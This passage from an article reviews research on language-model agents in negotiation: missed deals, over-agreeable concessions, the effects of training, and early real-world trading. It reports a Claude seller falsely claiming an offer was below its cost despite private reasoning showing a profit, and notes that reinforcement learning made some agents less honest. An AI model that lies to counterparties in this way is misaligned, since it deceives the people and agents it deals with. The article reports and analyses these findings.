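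One remedy is to give the exact values to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had four of the models propose a swap to maximise total gains, and each agent could accept or refuse it. Mediators with exact values came close to the maximum, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better when they knew only the rankings than when they knew the exact values.

### Which missed deals are mistakes?

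Theory predicts that even rational bargainers will miss some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that two traders who can't tell whether any price would suit both will often have to miss some good trades. But this doesn't explain the delays in the supply-chain negotiations, where rational players would always agree within two rounds, or the outcomes of the auctions with exact values.

Erdogan and colleagues reproduce two conversations that show how difficult it can be to tell hard bargaining from error. In the first, both agents were Claude Sonnet 5. The seller, whose cost was 35, asked for 70 and then 55. The buyer valued the item at 41.4 but accepted 55, even though it had concluded in its written reasoning that it would lose 13.6 and should refuse. The software blocked the trade, and both got nothing.

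The buyer was plainly wrong to accept, but the seller's price had already lost them the deal. The buyer was on its last message and could only accept or refuse, and refusing would also have left both with nothing. The seller's price was defensible, and a rational seller could have lost this deal too. The seller knew only that the buyer's value lay between 35 and 100. Leaving aside what it could learn from the buyer's earlier offer, it would have maximised its expected profit by asking for 67.5.

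In the second conversation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller falsely replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6. This bluff made sense because the buyer could still raise its offer, and it did, to 26. The seller then repeated the false claim and refused 26 in the final message. That was a mistake, because it gave up a profit of 3.6 when there was no later round in which to get a better offer.

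Stronger models rarely accept deals that lose them money. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of 270 negotiations, but never when it knew both sides' limits. In 11 of the 13 cases, it recommended refusing in its own explanation. Erdogan and colleagues ran the models with little reasoning effort, so more thinking might prevent some of these mistakes. Liang and Xu found that at least one side accepted a losing contract in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but in none between two copies of any provider's strongest model. An automatic check of each contract's profit would catch these mistakes.

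A profit check can't catch incompatible prices, because each trader's price is within its own limit. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, had some of the largest losses in the auctions. Better arithmetic therefore seems unlikely to solve this problem.

### Do agents give away too much?

Language models may bargain badly because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them too eager to please. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), compared 216 people, two models that are now old (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and statistical agents that updated their beliefs about other players after each offer. Groups of three traded coloured chips with private values. The paper suggests training on cooperative conversations as one possible reason for how the language models behaved.

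The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, and the other players rarely refused. But many of these trades created little value, so frequent agreement was a poor sign of success. The statistical agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, yet they achieved the largest total gains, 74% of the maximum in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people.

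Newer models also reach agreement easily but differ in what they get. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench in which 13 models each negotiated 1,800 times with a program whose behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. These are some of the results:

| Model | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Own share of the gains in those deals |
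|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% |

All 13 models got less, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the program's messages carried real clues about whether it was inclined to concede or hold firm, even though such clues should help. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure also made them bargain worse. Yet the models almost never signed a deal when no deal could benefit both sides.

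The supply-chain results suggest that agents tend towards equal splits rather than conceding too much in general. When theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the gains, the buyer got 40%, and when theory predicted 91%, the buyer got 71%. Qwen3-Max is an exception. As a seller, it kept only 27% of the gains against the strongest OpenAI and Google models, and it also agreed to less efficient quantities.

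Conceding quickly doesn't guarantee more deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest share of the gains (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%). As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its cost, then lowered its price quickly, and got 77% of the gains with a deal rate of 96%.

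Over-agreeableness therefore explains who gets the gains better than why deals fail. An agent that was merely over-agreeable would close too many deals, but in the auctions, trades failed because both sides asked for too much.

Training can make agents miss more deals or fewer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations. The models learned to hold out for better terms, but when the larger one was selling to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Even if it got 68% of the gains from each deal, the top of the range reported for trained sellers, it would get only 34% of all the gains available, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then raised the deal rate to 99% but returned the seller's share to where it began.

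Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen3 model for its share of the gains, but their agents became tougher and less honest. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the buyer could afford. When they trained buyer and seller together, the pair closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available gains. The choice of opponent may explain the difference, since an untrained small model gives in to extreme demands more readily than GPT-4.1 does.

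### Agents trading for real people

There is little evidence from real trades. In a December 2025 experiment called Project Deal, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and that the participants then exchanged the goods. According to Liang and Xu, agents using more capable models sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. They also mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

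These figures show that agents can close real deals, but not how many good ones they missed. In an ordinary market nobody records what both sides would have accepted, so missed deals don't appear in the data. Project Deal is a partial exception, because participants told their agents what prices they hoped for or would pay. Comparing those instructions with the completed sales would give a first estimate of how much potential gain the agents missed.
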